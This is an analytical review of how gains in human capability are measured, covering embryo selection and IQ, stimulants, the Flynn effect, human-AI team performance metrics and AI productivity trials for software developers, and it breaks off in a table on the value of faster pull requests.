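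Better scores will increase the gains from embryo selection, but only to a limit. Nucleus says that its score captures about 62 per cent of the variation that common genetic variants can explain. If so, a perfect score based on those variants would predict about 31 per cent of the variation in intelligence and give a gain of 9 IQ points from selecting among ten embryos. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* calculated the same ceiling from the data of a decade ago. Nobody can yet check the gains directly by comparing adults selected in this way with adults who were not, because the first baby born after polygenic selection was born in mid-2020.

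### Selecting many times

Shulman and Bostrom expected significant but probably not drastic effects from a single round of selection. They saw much more potential in repeating it. *Choose the best of your virtual children* quotes their four steps:

1. Read the genes of a set of embryos and select those with the best scores.
2. Extract stem cells from the selected embryos and turn them into sperm and eggs, which would mature within six months.
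3. Cross the new sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until large genetic changes have built up.

If every round added 11.5 points, ten rounds would add 115 points in about five years. So Bostrom suggests in his book that genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member is more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived.

Nobody can yet carry out repeated rounds of embryo selection in humans. *iterated embryo selection*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, identifies the main obstacle as making sperm and eggs from embryonic stem cells. Later rounds would tend to add less, because selection reduces the genetic variation it depends on. Avoiding inbreeding would require many donors or a good deal of selection against harmful genes. Using many donors would make the children less closely related to the parents raising them.

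The measurement problem is just as serious. An IQ of 215 would be more than seven and a half standard deviations above average, and no norm group could contain such a person. The 115-point gain is a sum of gene effects estimated in ordinary people, which assumes that each variant would contribute as much in a combination of genes that no human has ever had. The result might be a person far more capable than anyone alive, but we could not infer how much more capable from the figure of 215.

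### What stimulants do to test scores

Drug researchers usually report effect sizes, which divide the difference in scores between the drug and placebo groups by the spread of scores. Methylphenidate, which doctors prescribe as Ritalin for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, has one of the largest reported effects in healthy people. *Pills or Push-Ups?*, a review of drugs and other ways to enhance cognition, cites an effect size of 1.4 from a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many trials) by Repantis and colleagues.

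The figure presumably refers to memory. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* reports that Repantis and colleagues found some effect on memory but no significant improvement in attention or in executive function, the ability to plan and control one's actions. An effect of 1.4 means that the average person on the drug outperforms about 92 per cent of people on the placebo, which would be remarkable if it applied to thinking in general. Some other experiments found that methylphenidate had no effect on planning or on spatial working memory, the ability to keep locations in mind while using them.

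*The impact of neuroscience on society* concludes that methylphenidate and amphetamine improve learning mainly on delayed tests of recall or recognition. This suggests that the drugs help the brain store memories. In *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, a randomised pilot trial, men took a placebo and either methylphenidate, caffeine or modafinil, which promotes wakefulness. Methylphenidate improved memory for facts 24 hours after learning, and caffeine improved sustained attention. Modafinil had no significant effect on any test. The paper describes the few benefits as task-specific and rather small.

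The memory effect of 1.4 standard deviations applies to one kind of task, so multiplying it by 15 to get 21 IQ points would be a mistake. On an IQ test with ten equally weighted parts, where scores on any two parts correlate at 0.5, a drug that raised one part by 1.4 standard deviations and left the rest unchanged would raise overall IQ by about 3 points. Even 3 points would overstate the gain in general ability, because the person has improved at only one of the ten tasks and may lose that improvement when the drug wears off.

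### Rising scores and measurement invariance

Whole populations have also gained IQ points, at a rate of about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century. This trend, known as the Flynn effect after the political scientist James Flynn, may now be ending. Test publishers update their norm groups to return the average to 100, which hides the rise.

Over eight decades, average IQ scores rose by 24 points, about the same as the gain from choosing the best of a thousand embryos with the genetic score that Shulman and Bostrom assumed. An average person from the start of the period would score about 76 by the norms at the end, lower than roughly 95 per cent of the later population. Flynn found it hard to believe that earlier generations were so much less intelligent.

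Psychologists study this problem through measurement invariance. A test is invariant between two groups if people with the same underlying ability can expect the same score on every part of it, whichever group they belong to. In the simplest model,

score on a part = *b* + *a* × ability + chance,

where *a* is how strongly that part depends on ability and *b* is the score that someone of average ability would get. If *a* and *b* are the same for both generations, a rise in ability must raise every part in proportion to its *a*. If *b* has risen for one part, people of the same ability now do better on it, perhaps because school or work has given them more practice with that kind of problem.

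The gains were large on puzzles involving abstract patterns and much smaller on vocabulary and arithmetic. Psychologists comparing older and newer generations have generally found that measurement invariance fails, so the rise in scores cannot be entirely due to a rise in general ability.

Some of the 24-point gain in scores may still reflect a gain in ability, though ability need not have risen by the full 24 points. *SRG 4* and its commenters discuss better nutrition, smaller families and less exposure to lead, all of which could improve brain development. One commenter roughly calculates that falling lead levels added perhaps five points between the late 1970s and the early 1990s.

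### Are the steps between scores equal?

Anyone who reports an average gain of 7 points assumes that a point means the same amount everywhere on the scale. The psychologist Joel Michell argues that psychologists have never established this. He holds that whether an attribute is quantitative is an empirical question, which researchers must test before they treat scores as measurements. Length passes this test because two rods laid end to end can equal the length of a third. Nobody has shown that the difference in intelligence between people scoring 90 and 100 equals that between people scoring 120 and 130. The normal curve isn't evidence of equal differences, because the test's publisher imposes it when converting ranks into scores.

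Many psychometricians, the specialists who design and analyse such tests, reply that equal steps are a useful approximation. IQ predicts school and job performance fairly well when they treat it as an interval scale, and mild stretching of the scale rarely changes their conclusions. Some go further and use the Rasch model, in which a person's odds of solving a problem depend only on the difference between the person's ability and the problem's difficulty:

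log(odds of success) = ability − difficulty

If the answers fit this model, each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor for every person and every problem, so the units are equal in that sense. The model also allows a kind of ratio, because one person can have twice another's odds on every problem in the test. This might mean a 2 per cent chance of success instead of 1 per cent on a hard problem, and 95 per cent instead of 90 on an easy one.

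Michell objects that the equal steps come from randomness in the answers. If people always solved every problem below their ability and failed every problem above it, the data would contain information only about the order of people and problems. It would be odd if removing error from a measurement destroyed the information about distances. Defenders can answer that the randomness is part of how people perform, so it is legitimate for a model to use it.

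The defenders have the better case for everyday statistics near the middle of the scale, where many people can be compared and exact distances matter little. Michell's doubts matter more for repeated embryo selection, which requires adding many gains together and extending the scale beyond any known person. Even if the steps are equal, doubling the odds of solving test problems does not mean that intelligence or anyone's research output has doubled.

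### From IQ points to discoveries

Higher scores seem to help people achieve more, even among the very able. *SRG 4* cites a study by Robertson and colleagues, who found that differences in cognitive performance among students in the top 1 per cent of quantitative ability predicted differences in their later careers.

The link Robertson and colleagues found between students' scores and their later success does not give a multiplier on research. Students with higher scores may also differ in interests, schooling and ambition, so their scores may not account for all of their success. Many career outcomes also depend on competition, so even if high scorers are twice as likely to become professors, raising everyone's score will not double the number of professorships. The study also compared individuals within one society, whereas a research multiplier would describe how fast a whole field advances.

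To see how much the answer depends on what one counts, suppose every child in a generation gained 7 IQ points and the spread of scores stayed the same.

| IQ above | People per million before | People per million after | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 159,000 | 297,000 | 1.9 |
| 130 | 22,800 | 62,600 | 2.8 |
| 145 | 1,350 | 5,650 | 4.2 |
| 160 | 32 | 205 | 6.5 |

These ratios are meaningful because a count of people has a true zero. The gain might multiply the number of discoverers by 6.5 if discoveries came only from people with IQs above 160, or by 1.9 if everyone above 115 contributed equally. Nobody knows which threshold is right, or whether there is one. One of the questions *SRG 4* lists for further study is how much better someone with an IQ of 150 is at genetics research than someone with an IQ of 120. Real gains would be much smaller because, according to *Embryo Selection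 For Intelligence*, probably no more than about 10 per cent of Americans would ever use IVF.

One commenter on *SRG 4* restates Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, replacing the machine that designs machines with an "ultraintelligent person" who improves people. Another replies that even someone far more gifted than history's best scientists could not master every field, because study takes time. The cycle of improvement would also be slow. Ten rounds of selection might take five years in the laboratory, but the resulting children would need about two more decades to grow up and train before they could improve the method.

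## Indices and experiments comparing people with and without AI

AI can improve a person's results without changing the person's abilities. Some researchers have proposed formulas for this improvement, based on how much of the thinking the machine does or how much benefit it brings for its cost. Others have run experiments that compare people using AI with people working alone, and sometimes with AI working alone. Whether the AI seems to have helped often depends on whether the comparison is with people alone or with AI alone.

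### Machine work divided by human work

Fulbright (2022), in *On Measuring Cognition and Cognitive Augmentation*, treats thinking as a process that turns information into a more valuable form. He takes his measure of complexity from Renaldo Vigo's theory of concept learning, in which a set of items is complex if people find it hard to learn what unites them. He then defines two quantities:

cognitive gain = (complexity of output − complexity of input) / complexity of input

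cognitive work = size of the change in complexity + complexity of anything discarded on the way

His augmentation factor divides the machine's share by the person's:

augmentation factor = machine's cognitive work / person's cognitive work

The factor is 0 for a person working alone and 1 when the person and machine do equal amounts of work, and it has no upper limit. Fulbright expects factors above 1 to mark a new age of thinking machines. He also defines a version that uses gain instead of work.

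Cognitive work and cognitive gain both have problems. Cognitive work includes wasted effort. If two programs each reduce some material from a complexity of 10 to 4, but one also writes and deletes drafts with a complexity of 20, that program has done 26 units of work and the other has done 6, for the same result. Cognitive gain has a confusing sign, since it is negative when the material becomes easier to learn. If a machine simplifies some material and a person complicates it, the ratio of their gains is negative.

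Reading the augmentation factor as a measure of how much the person has been amplified is a bigger mistake, because the factor rises whenever the person contributes less. If a person does 10 units of work and a machine does 990, the factor is 99. If the person stops after one unit and the machine still does 990, the factor rises to 990, although the pair has done less work. If the person does nothing, the factor is infinite, even though the machine is working alone. Fulbright and Walters (2022), in *Synthetic Expertise*, accept that augmentation will become "a senseless quantity to measure" once machines reach expert level without human help, but the factor is misleading well before then.

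A multiplier would compare the pair's work with what the person could do alone. If the person in the example can do only 10 units alone, the pair's 1,000 units give a multiplier of 100, close to the factor of 99. If the same person could have done 100 units alone but left most of them to the machine, the multiplier is 10 and the factor is still 99. Fulbright and Walters also give a formula for the percentage change in performance, which is the pair's score minus the person's solo score, divided by the solo score. That formula does measure amplification if the score has a true zero.

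### A case study with written hints

In *Calculating Cognitive Augmentation*, Fulbright (2022) concedes that his earlier metrics are useless in practice because complexity is so hard to measure. He instead proposes measuring results by cognitive accuracy, the tendency to produce a desired answer, and cognitive precision, the tendency to produce nothing else.

To try out the measures, Fulbright gave 46 students ten minutes to list ways to stop fragments of clay targets from harming the grass at a shooting range. A third of the students saw only the problem, another third also saw five written hints, such as "use a disposable object", and the rest saw ten. The hints stood in for a machine adviser, and no AI took part. Fulbright sorted the students' 128 answers into ideas for changing the field, the gun or the target. He counted changes to the target, such as making it biodegradable, as the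 desired kind because the other ideas were more obvious.

| Hints | Answers about the target | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 73% |
| Five | 40% | 60% |
| Ten | 47% | 53% |

Fulbright reports that ten hints raised cognitive accuracy by 74 per cent and cognitive precision by 27 per cent, but both figures express the same result. Every answer either concerned the target or did not, so when one share rose by 20 percentage points, the other fell by 20. A change of 20 points is 74 per cent of a share that started at 27 per cent, and 27 per cent of one that started at 73 per cent.

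The result also depends on which answers Fulbright desired. He picked the hints to steer students towards changing the target. If he had preferred ideas for protecting the field, the same hints would have cut the share of desired answers from 61 to 43 per cent, lowering accuracy by about 30 per cent. The groups were also small. If each group wrote about a third of the answers, the 20-point difference has a margin of error of about 20 points, and more if answers by the same student tend to be similar. The study suggests that hints can change which ideas people think of in ten minutes, but it provides little evidence of how much AI amplifies anyone.

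### Benefit per unit invested

In *The Turing Ratio* (2003), Masum, Christensen and Oppacher proposed a framework for comparing people and programs on the same task, even when the programs are far better. Their examples include ratings that come from pairwise contests, which is how chess ratings work. Under the standard chess formula, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about 10 to 1, whether the players are beginners or champions. The method can rank a program above every human as long as the program has opponents to play. But like IQ scores, such ratings have no true zero.

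They define intelligence amplification as the computational benefit gained relative to the investment, which includes programmers' time and hardware. A script that takes an hour to write and saves 100 hours has an amplification of 100. A system that takes a million hours to build and saves 20 million has an amplification of only 20, though it saves 200,000 times as much work as the script. Amplification would double if the investment halved, even if nobody got any more done. This is a rate of return, which is useful for deciding what to build but doesn't measure how far a person's abilities have grown.

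The framework also includes task breadth, which weights each ratio by how often the task comes up and how much it matters. This guards against calling a program intelligent just because it excels at one game. The weighted average can still overstate the overall gain. If a tool makes a tenth of someone's work 100 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the average is 10.9, but the whole job takes 90 per cent of the original time, so the person works only 1.11 times as fast.

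### Amplification and delegation

None of these measures shows whether people lose skill by relying on a machine. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, therefore combine two measures. Their amplification index is the percentage by which a person and an AI working together outperform the better of the two working alone. Their drift rate tracks how the person's score changes over time on tests taken without the AI. The result counts as amplification only if the pair outperforms both partners and the person's own ability does not decline. If people hand over the reasoning and their own skills fade, it counts as delegation. So far, Di Santi and Florida have tried the measures only in a computer simulation, where no pair outperformed the better partner until the researchers added a term that let human ability boost the joint result.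 That outcome follows from the equations they chose and is not evidence about real people.

### Better than the person, or better than both

Human augmentation means that a person with AI does better than the person alone. Human–AI synergy is harder to achieve because the person with AI must outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. Fulbright and Walters report that an AI system detected 95.0 per cent of melanomas, compared with 86.6 per cent for a group of 58 dermatologists, and suggest that dermatologists would therefore improve by working with it. Dermatologists may well improve, but the comparison does not show that a dermatologist with the system would match the system alone.

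*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. A positive effect size means the combination did better than the baseline.

| Experiments | Baseline | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
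|---|---|---|---|
| All | Person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| All | Better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing among set options | Better of person and AI | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | Better of person and AI | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person better than AI | Better of person and AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than person | Better of person and AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

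On average, AI helped people, with an effect size of 0.64. If scores follow a normal curve, a typical person with AI did better than about 74 per cent of people without it. But people and AI together scored worse on average than the better of the two alone, so AI augmented people's performance but did not produce synergy.

Creative tasks looked more promising than decisions, and the difference was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest this is because creative work mixes inspiration, which people can supply, with routine filling-in that AI does well. But the evidence on creative tasks is thin, with only 34 effect sizes, and their average could plausibly be zero.

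The results depended even more on whether the person or the AI was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues describe earlier experiments that used the same design and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people alone were 55 per cent accurate, the AI alone 73 per cent, and people using the AI 69 per cent. When identifying birds in photographs, people alone were 81 per cent accurate, the AI alone again 73 per cent, and people using the AI 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI.

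A rough calculation fits this explanation. Suppose that the person and the AI made their mistakes independently, and that people kept any answer the AI agreed with. On the hotel reviews, the two would disagree about 48 per cent of the time, and the AI would be right in just over two-thirds of those cases. To reach 69 per cent overall, people must have settled only about 60 per cent of the disagreements correctly, so they would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer. On the birds, the same assumptions imply that people were right in about 61 per cent of the disagreements before seeing the AI's answer and about 86 per cent after seeing it.

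In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) give formal conditions for synergy between people and AI. Synergy depends on whether each partner's errors get corrected when the other is right, which can't be determined from average accuracy alone. In seven clinical case studies, they found what they call a dominance trap, in which the AI was so much more accurate than the clinicians that its lead could discourage them from correcting it, and synergy was lost. Synergy was still possible when clinicians trusted the AI too much, as long as the two tended to make different mistakes.

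Feedback may help people learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the studies in the meta-analysis and found higher synergy in those that gave participants feedback on outcomes. Most of the studies gave people little chance to learn this way. The studies with and without feedback also differed in their tasks and participants, so feedback may not be the whole cause.

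About 85 per cent of the effect sizes in Vaccaro and colleagues' averages came from decisions among set options, and people made the final choice in over 95 per cent of the systems. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance, too few to show whether that works better. The experiments date from before mid-2023, and AI has improved a great deal since. If the pattern in the table holds, better AI should make augmentation larger and synergy rarer. Where the AI was better than the person, augmentation averaged 0.74, but the combination performed much worse than the AI alone.

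### Ratios of scores

Effect sizes cannot be read as multipliers. If unaided people average 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, an effect of 0.64 raises the average to 56.4, or 1.13 times the unaided average. With a standard deviation of 40, the same effect raises it to 75.6, or 1.51 times.

Campero and colleagues (2022), in *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-Computer Systems*, proposed dividing average scores instead:

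ratio = average score together / average score of the better partner alone

The denominator can also be the person's score alone, in which case the ratio tests augmentation instead of synergy. In 79 published results, the mean and median ratios were both about 1, over half of the studies found a loss, and the highest ratio was 1.36. The supplement to a later version of the paper, *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-AI Systems*, includes a survey of 49 researchers in the field. Their median guesses were higher, at 1.2 for the average ratio and 2.0 for the maximum.

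The supplement lists every result, so readers can compare baselines. The table below shows six of the results. The ratios to the person alone are calculated from the listed scores.

| Task and measure | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Ratio to person alone | Ratio to better partner | Ratio to better partner, in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing food ingredients (accuracy) | 17% | 75% | 33% | 1.94 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
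| Diagnosing skin conditions (accuracy) | 46% | 66% | 58% | 1.26 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Classifying programming problems (F1 score) | 54% | 86% | 87% | 1.61 | 1.01 | 1.09 |
| Answering questions (accuracy) | 57% | 50% | 78% | 1.36 | 1.36 | 2.59 |
| Classifying endoscopy images (sensitivity) | 93% | 89% | 96% | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.75 |
| Detecting objects in images (precision) | 98% | 86% | 96% | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.54 |

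In an experiment on editing food ingredients, people with AI scored 1.9 times as high on accuracy as people without it, but only 0.44 times as high as the AI alone. Both ratios are correct, so whether the combination looks like an improvement depends on which baseline is used.

The last column accounts for the ceiling on scores. Nobody can score more than 100 per cent, so a person who starts at 57 per cent can improve by a factor of at most 1.75, and a person who starts at 93 per cent by at most 1.08. On the endoscopy images, sensitivity (the share of real cases that the reader finds) rose from 93 to 96 per cent, a ratio of only 1.03, but missed cases fell from 7 to 4 per cent. That fall could matter much more to a patient with the disease than "3 per cent better" suggests.

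As a remedy, Campero and colleagues convert each score into odds by dividing the share of successes by the share of failures. A score of 93 per cent becomes odds of about 13 to 1, and 96 per cent becomes 24 to 1. The supplement gives the ratio of these odds as 1.75, presumably calculated from unrounded scores. The conversion never turns a gain into a loss, but it always moves the ratio further from 1. When people detected objects with AI, precision fell from 98 to 96 per cent, but the odds fell by almost half.

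The choice between percentages and odds depends partly on how much the last few errors matter. The supplement argues that improvements near a limit deserve emphasis when they save lives or prevent plane crashes. It contrasts these with cutting the cost of a customised report from one cent to a tenth of a cent, a tenfold improvement that may be worth nothing.

Tests also have a floor, which is the score a person would get by guessing. If half of the hotel reviews in the earlier example were fake, that floor would be 50 per cent. People alone would then have scored 5 points above chance, and people with AI 19 points above it. With AI, accuracy was 1.25 times as high, the odds of being right were 1.8 times as high, and the margin over chance was 3.8 times as high. As with IQ scores, the ratio depends on where zero is. The supplement includes the caveat that percentages do not strictly meet Stevens's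 standard for a ratio scale.

Campero and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 100 programmers wrote software. The language model GPT-3 made them 1.27 times as fast. This ratio is easier to interpret than most because speed has a true zero and no ceiling in this range. In another part, 50 people who could not program used GPT-3 and did about as well as the programmers, at lower cost. Neither they nor GPT-3 could have done the task alone. Campero and colleagues call this a very strong form of synergy, but no multiplier can be calculated for it because both baselines are zero. Vaccaro and colleagues had to exclude such cases from their meta-analysis, which may therefore have missed some of the largest benefits.

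### Does the AI's own score predict the benefit?

In *ChatBench* (2025), Chang, Anderson and Hofman tested whether an AI's score on a standard exam predicts how well people do with its help. They used 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Participants answered some questions alone and others while chatting with a randomly assigned model, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. They earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

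In mathematics, people with GPT-4o did significantly better than people alone but significantly worse than GPT-4o alone, which is again augmentation without synergy. People introduced ambiguity when they put the questions in their own words, though they sometimes noticed the AI's mistakes. Llama made more mistakes than GPT-4o, and in mathematics people using Llama did no worse than Llama alone. GPT-4o's lead over Llama therefore shrank from an average of 25 percentage points when the models worked alone to 9 points when people went straight to the AI and 5 when they tried the question themselves first.

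The score of an AI working alone is an unreliable baseline because it depends on how the AI is asked to answer. Chang and colleagues measured it once by requiring a single letter as the answer and once by letting the model reply freely. The single-letter scores differed from the scores of people with AI by an average of 21 points, and the free-reply scores by 10. An evaluator who forces a model to answer without showing its reasoning may therefore underestimate the AI and report synergy, when the same combination could show a loss against a free-reply baseline.

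The Stanford Digital Economy Lab and Kulveit, Gavenčiak and colleagues both propose evaluating people and AI as a team instead of testing models alone, which they argue rewards AI systems for replacing people. *ChatBench* shows that the usual exams miss some effects of people working with AI, which a team score would capture. But without the AI's solo score for comparison, nobody could tell whether the people had contributed anything.

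Another possible baseline is a team of two people. The randomised experiment in *Collaborating with AI Agents* found that a person paired with an AI agent produced about as many advertisements as a pair of people, with better text and worse images. The multiplier is about 1 per team and about 2 per person, because the team with AI had one person instead of two. A company counting salaries might prefer the per-person figure, but it doesn't mean that the AI doubled anyone's ability to think.

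### Ability alone and ability with AI

A comparison of results with and without AI cannot show how the improvement happened. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) points out that the AI may have added to what the person knew, replaced the person's effort, or combined with it to produce something neither the person nor the AI could produce alone. For example, a person who copies every answer from a good AI will show a large gain.

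Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, try to separate these contributions with item response theory, the family of models that includes the Rasch model. They give each person two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with AI. A simplified version looks like this:

log(odds of success alone) = solo ability − difficulty

log(odds of success with AI) = collaborative ability + strength of the AI − difficulty

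The statistical model estimates all the unknowns together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Because it includes question difficulty, an easy set of questions does not make the AI look more helpful than it is. Riedl and Weidmann applied the full version of their model to data from 667 people using GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. *ChatBench* used the same two AI models and probably the same data.

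Riedl and Weidmann found that GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points and Llama by 23. They call this "synergy", but they compare people using AI with people working alone, which is usually called human augmentation. People with high solo ability still did best overall, while those with lower ability gained most. People with better theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and don't know, did better when working with AI but not when working alone.

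*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* reports further evidence that the two abilities differ. A model that separated them predicted answers better than the alternative by about five standard errors, far more than chance would explain. People who did well with AI on questions it could solve also tended to do well on questions it could not, with a correlation of 0.80. If they had succeeded only by copying the AI's answers, their performance on one kind of question should have been a poor predictor of their performance on the other. The results therefore count against copying as the full explanation, though many participants may have copied some answers.

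The same paper says that access to AI did not benefit people with a theory-of-mind score of zero. The estimated effect was −0.07, but the interval ran from −0.84 to 0.70, so the data are consistent with a sizeable benefit or harm. A safer conclusion is that the study could not detect a benefit for these people.

The method separates two abilities, but neither can be used in a ratio to calculate a multiplier, because neither has a true zero. As in the Rasch model, the same proportional increase in odds also raises the chance of success by different factors, depending on the starting point. Suppose AI adds 1.5 to everyone's log odds, which multiplies the odds by about 4.5. Someone with a 20 per cent chance of solving a problem then has a 53 per cent chance, 2.6 times as high. Someone with a 90 per cent chance rises to almost 98 per cent, only 1.08 times as high. Riedl and Weidmann call AI a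 cognitive amplifier on difficult tasks, and their model adjusts for difficulty. In raw percentages, however, AI would seem to amplify people more on difficult tasks even if it improved the odds equally on all tasks.

### Multipliers with wide intervals

Small trials can produce impressive multipliers that are compatible with no effect. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial with 153 novices that found no significant difference on its main outcome. A later statistical model estimated that people with AI did about 1.4 times as well per task, but the interval included 1, which means no effect. Quoting either result alone could mislead, because the trial shows neither that AI was useless nor that it improved performance by 40 per cent.

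The number of people a trial needs depends on the baseline success rate as well as the multiplier. Suppose 50 per cent of unaided people succeed at a task and AI raises this to 70 per cent, a multiplier of 1.4. Researchers would need about 90 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of finding a significant difference. If AI raises success from 10 to 14 per cent, the multiplier is the same, but they would need about 1,000 people in each group. Trials of hard tasks, where few people succeed without help, are therefore the most likely to miss a real gain. Any significant gain they do find will tend to be an overestimate, because only an unusually large difference is significant in a small sample.

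## Productivity multipliers for software developers

Software developers took up AI early, and the systems that store their code also record when they wrote it and what happened to it afterwards. Researchers have used these records, along with experiments and surveys, to estimate how much AI multiplies a developer's work. Their estimates range from 0.84 to more than 17, largely because the studies measure different things. Time saved is how long a task takes without AI divided by how long it takes with AI. Quantity produced is the number of pieces of work a developer finishes in a month with AI divided by the number without it. Value produced is the same ratio for what the work is worth to employers or users. A developer who finishes twice as many pieces of work doubles the value only if the extra pieces are as useful as the rest.

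### An experiment in which AI slowed people down

Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reported a randomised trial of time saved in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The 16 participants maintained large public software projects, averaging over a million lines of code, and had worked on them for five years on average. Each developer listed jobs the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for that job. Listing the jobs in advance mattered because AI can lead developers to write longer code or split one job into several, which makes them look productive.

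The developers completed 246 jobs, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Jobs took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). Nobody, including the developers, had expected AI to slow the work down.

| | Change in time with AI | Multiplier on speed |
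|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast beforehand | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 1.25 |
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% | 1.64 |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% | 1.61 |
| Measured result | +19% | 0.84 |

The developers were reasonably good at judging which jobs would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, both with and without AI. They misjudged only how AI would affect those times, and weeks of experience hardly changed their estimates of its effect.

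Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. The developers were over-optimistic about AI, they already knew their projects very well, and the projects were large and complicated. The AI was also unreliable (developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions), and it lacked the unwritten knowledge that long-serving contributors have. The sample was too small to establish how much each factor contributed. Several of them would be absent from a new or unfamiliar project, so the result is compatible with a large speed-up there.

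Measuring productivity by lines of code per hour would have shown a gain instead of a slowdown. When developers could use AI, they wrote 47 per cent more lines for each hour they had forecast a job would take. The jobs took 19 per cent longer, so they wrote roughly 1.24 times as many lines per hour worked. Some of the extra code may have been worthwhile, because some developers said that AI led them to do more than the job required.

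Trials that set everyone the same task have found that AI saves time. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers one complex assignment and estimated that AI cut the time by about 21 per cent, a multiplier of 1.27, though with a wide confidence interval. They warned that their result, from Google's internal tools in the summer of 2024, might not hold for other tools or later years. The same caution applies to the slowdown, which was found among experts working on familiar code with the tools of early 2025.

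### Missing developers and missing tasks

METR began a new experiment with newer tools in August 2025, when many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. The results, published in February (METR 2026), cover 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18 per cent less time with AI, a multiplier of 1.22. The 47 new recruits took 4 per cent less, a multiplier of 1.04. The intervals for the change in time were −38 to +9 per cent for the first group and −15 to +9 per cent for the second, so both included no effect.

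METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably deterred others. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

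A few such omissions can hide most of a gain. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and a tenth that takes twenty hours without AI and two with it. If she submits only the nine, the measured multiplier is 1. All ten would take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a multiplier of 1.9.

Timing the work had also become harder. Developers would start an AI agent, a program that carries out a task with little supervision, and work on something else while it ran, so it was unclear how to divide their hours between the tasks. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. The ten-task example also assumes that the developer would have spent twenty hours on the tenth task without AI. If she would have dropped it instead, AI let her finish an extra task but did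 not save her eighteen hours.

### When AI speeds up only part of a job

Developers also attend meetings, write documents and discuss designs, so a multiplier on coding is larger than the multiplier on their whole job. Suppose that before AI, a share *p* of working time went on tasks that AI makes *s* times faster. Work that used to take one day now takes (1 − *p*) days for the unchanged part and *p*/*s* days for the accelerated part. Dividing the old time by the new gives

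overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. METR (2026) gives an example in a note on how people switch between tasks. An engineer spends four hours a day writing documents and four writing pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before merging. AI doubles her speed at pull requests but does not speed up the documents. Work that used to take eight hours now takes six, so she is 8/6 = 1.33 times as fast overall. Even if AI wrote the pull requests instantly, the documents would still take four hours, so the multiplier could not exceed 2. Licklider's figure of 6.7 for his own work in 1957 is the same kind of limit, with *p* at 85 per cent.

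Amdahl's law uses the share of time a task took before it was sped up, which is easy to confuse with its share afterwards. In an analysis of its staff's coding sessions, METR (2026) imagines a researcher who spends four hours coding with AI, at four times the unaided speed, and four hours in meetings. METR calculates an overall multiplier of 2.5, because the same eight-hour day would have taken 20 hours without AI, with 16 spent coding. But if the researcher also divided the day equally between coding and meetings before using AI, Amdahl's law gives only 1.6, because the old day's work now takes five hours, with one spent coding. The researcher uses the three hours saved to do more coding.

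### Tasks that people add because they are cheap

Whether 2.5 or 1.6 is more accurate depends on the value of the additional coding. METR therefore separates the time saved on old tasks, which people did before AI, from the time saved on new tasks, which they choose once they have AI. If the engineer in the earlier example still spends half her day on pull requests, she now writes eight a day instead of four. Without AI, her new workload would take twelve hours, so the multiplier on new tasks is 12/8 = 1.5, compared with 1.33 on old tasks.

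The gain in value should fall between the two. She could have written more than four pull requests before, but she preferred to spend the time on documents, so the fifth and later ones were presumably worth less to her than the hour each would have taken. Counting an hour saved for each of them therefore overstates the benefit, while counting only the old tasks understates it, because she gets some use from the extra pull requests.

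METR illustrates this by defining value as √(documents × pull requests). The table shows the three multipliers if pull requests become two, five or a hundred times faster and the developer keeps dividing her time equally between the two.

| Speed-up on pull requests | Multiplier on old tasks | Multiplier on value | Multiplier on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
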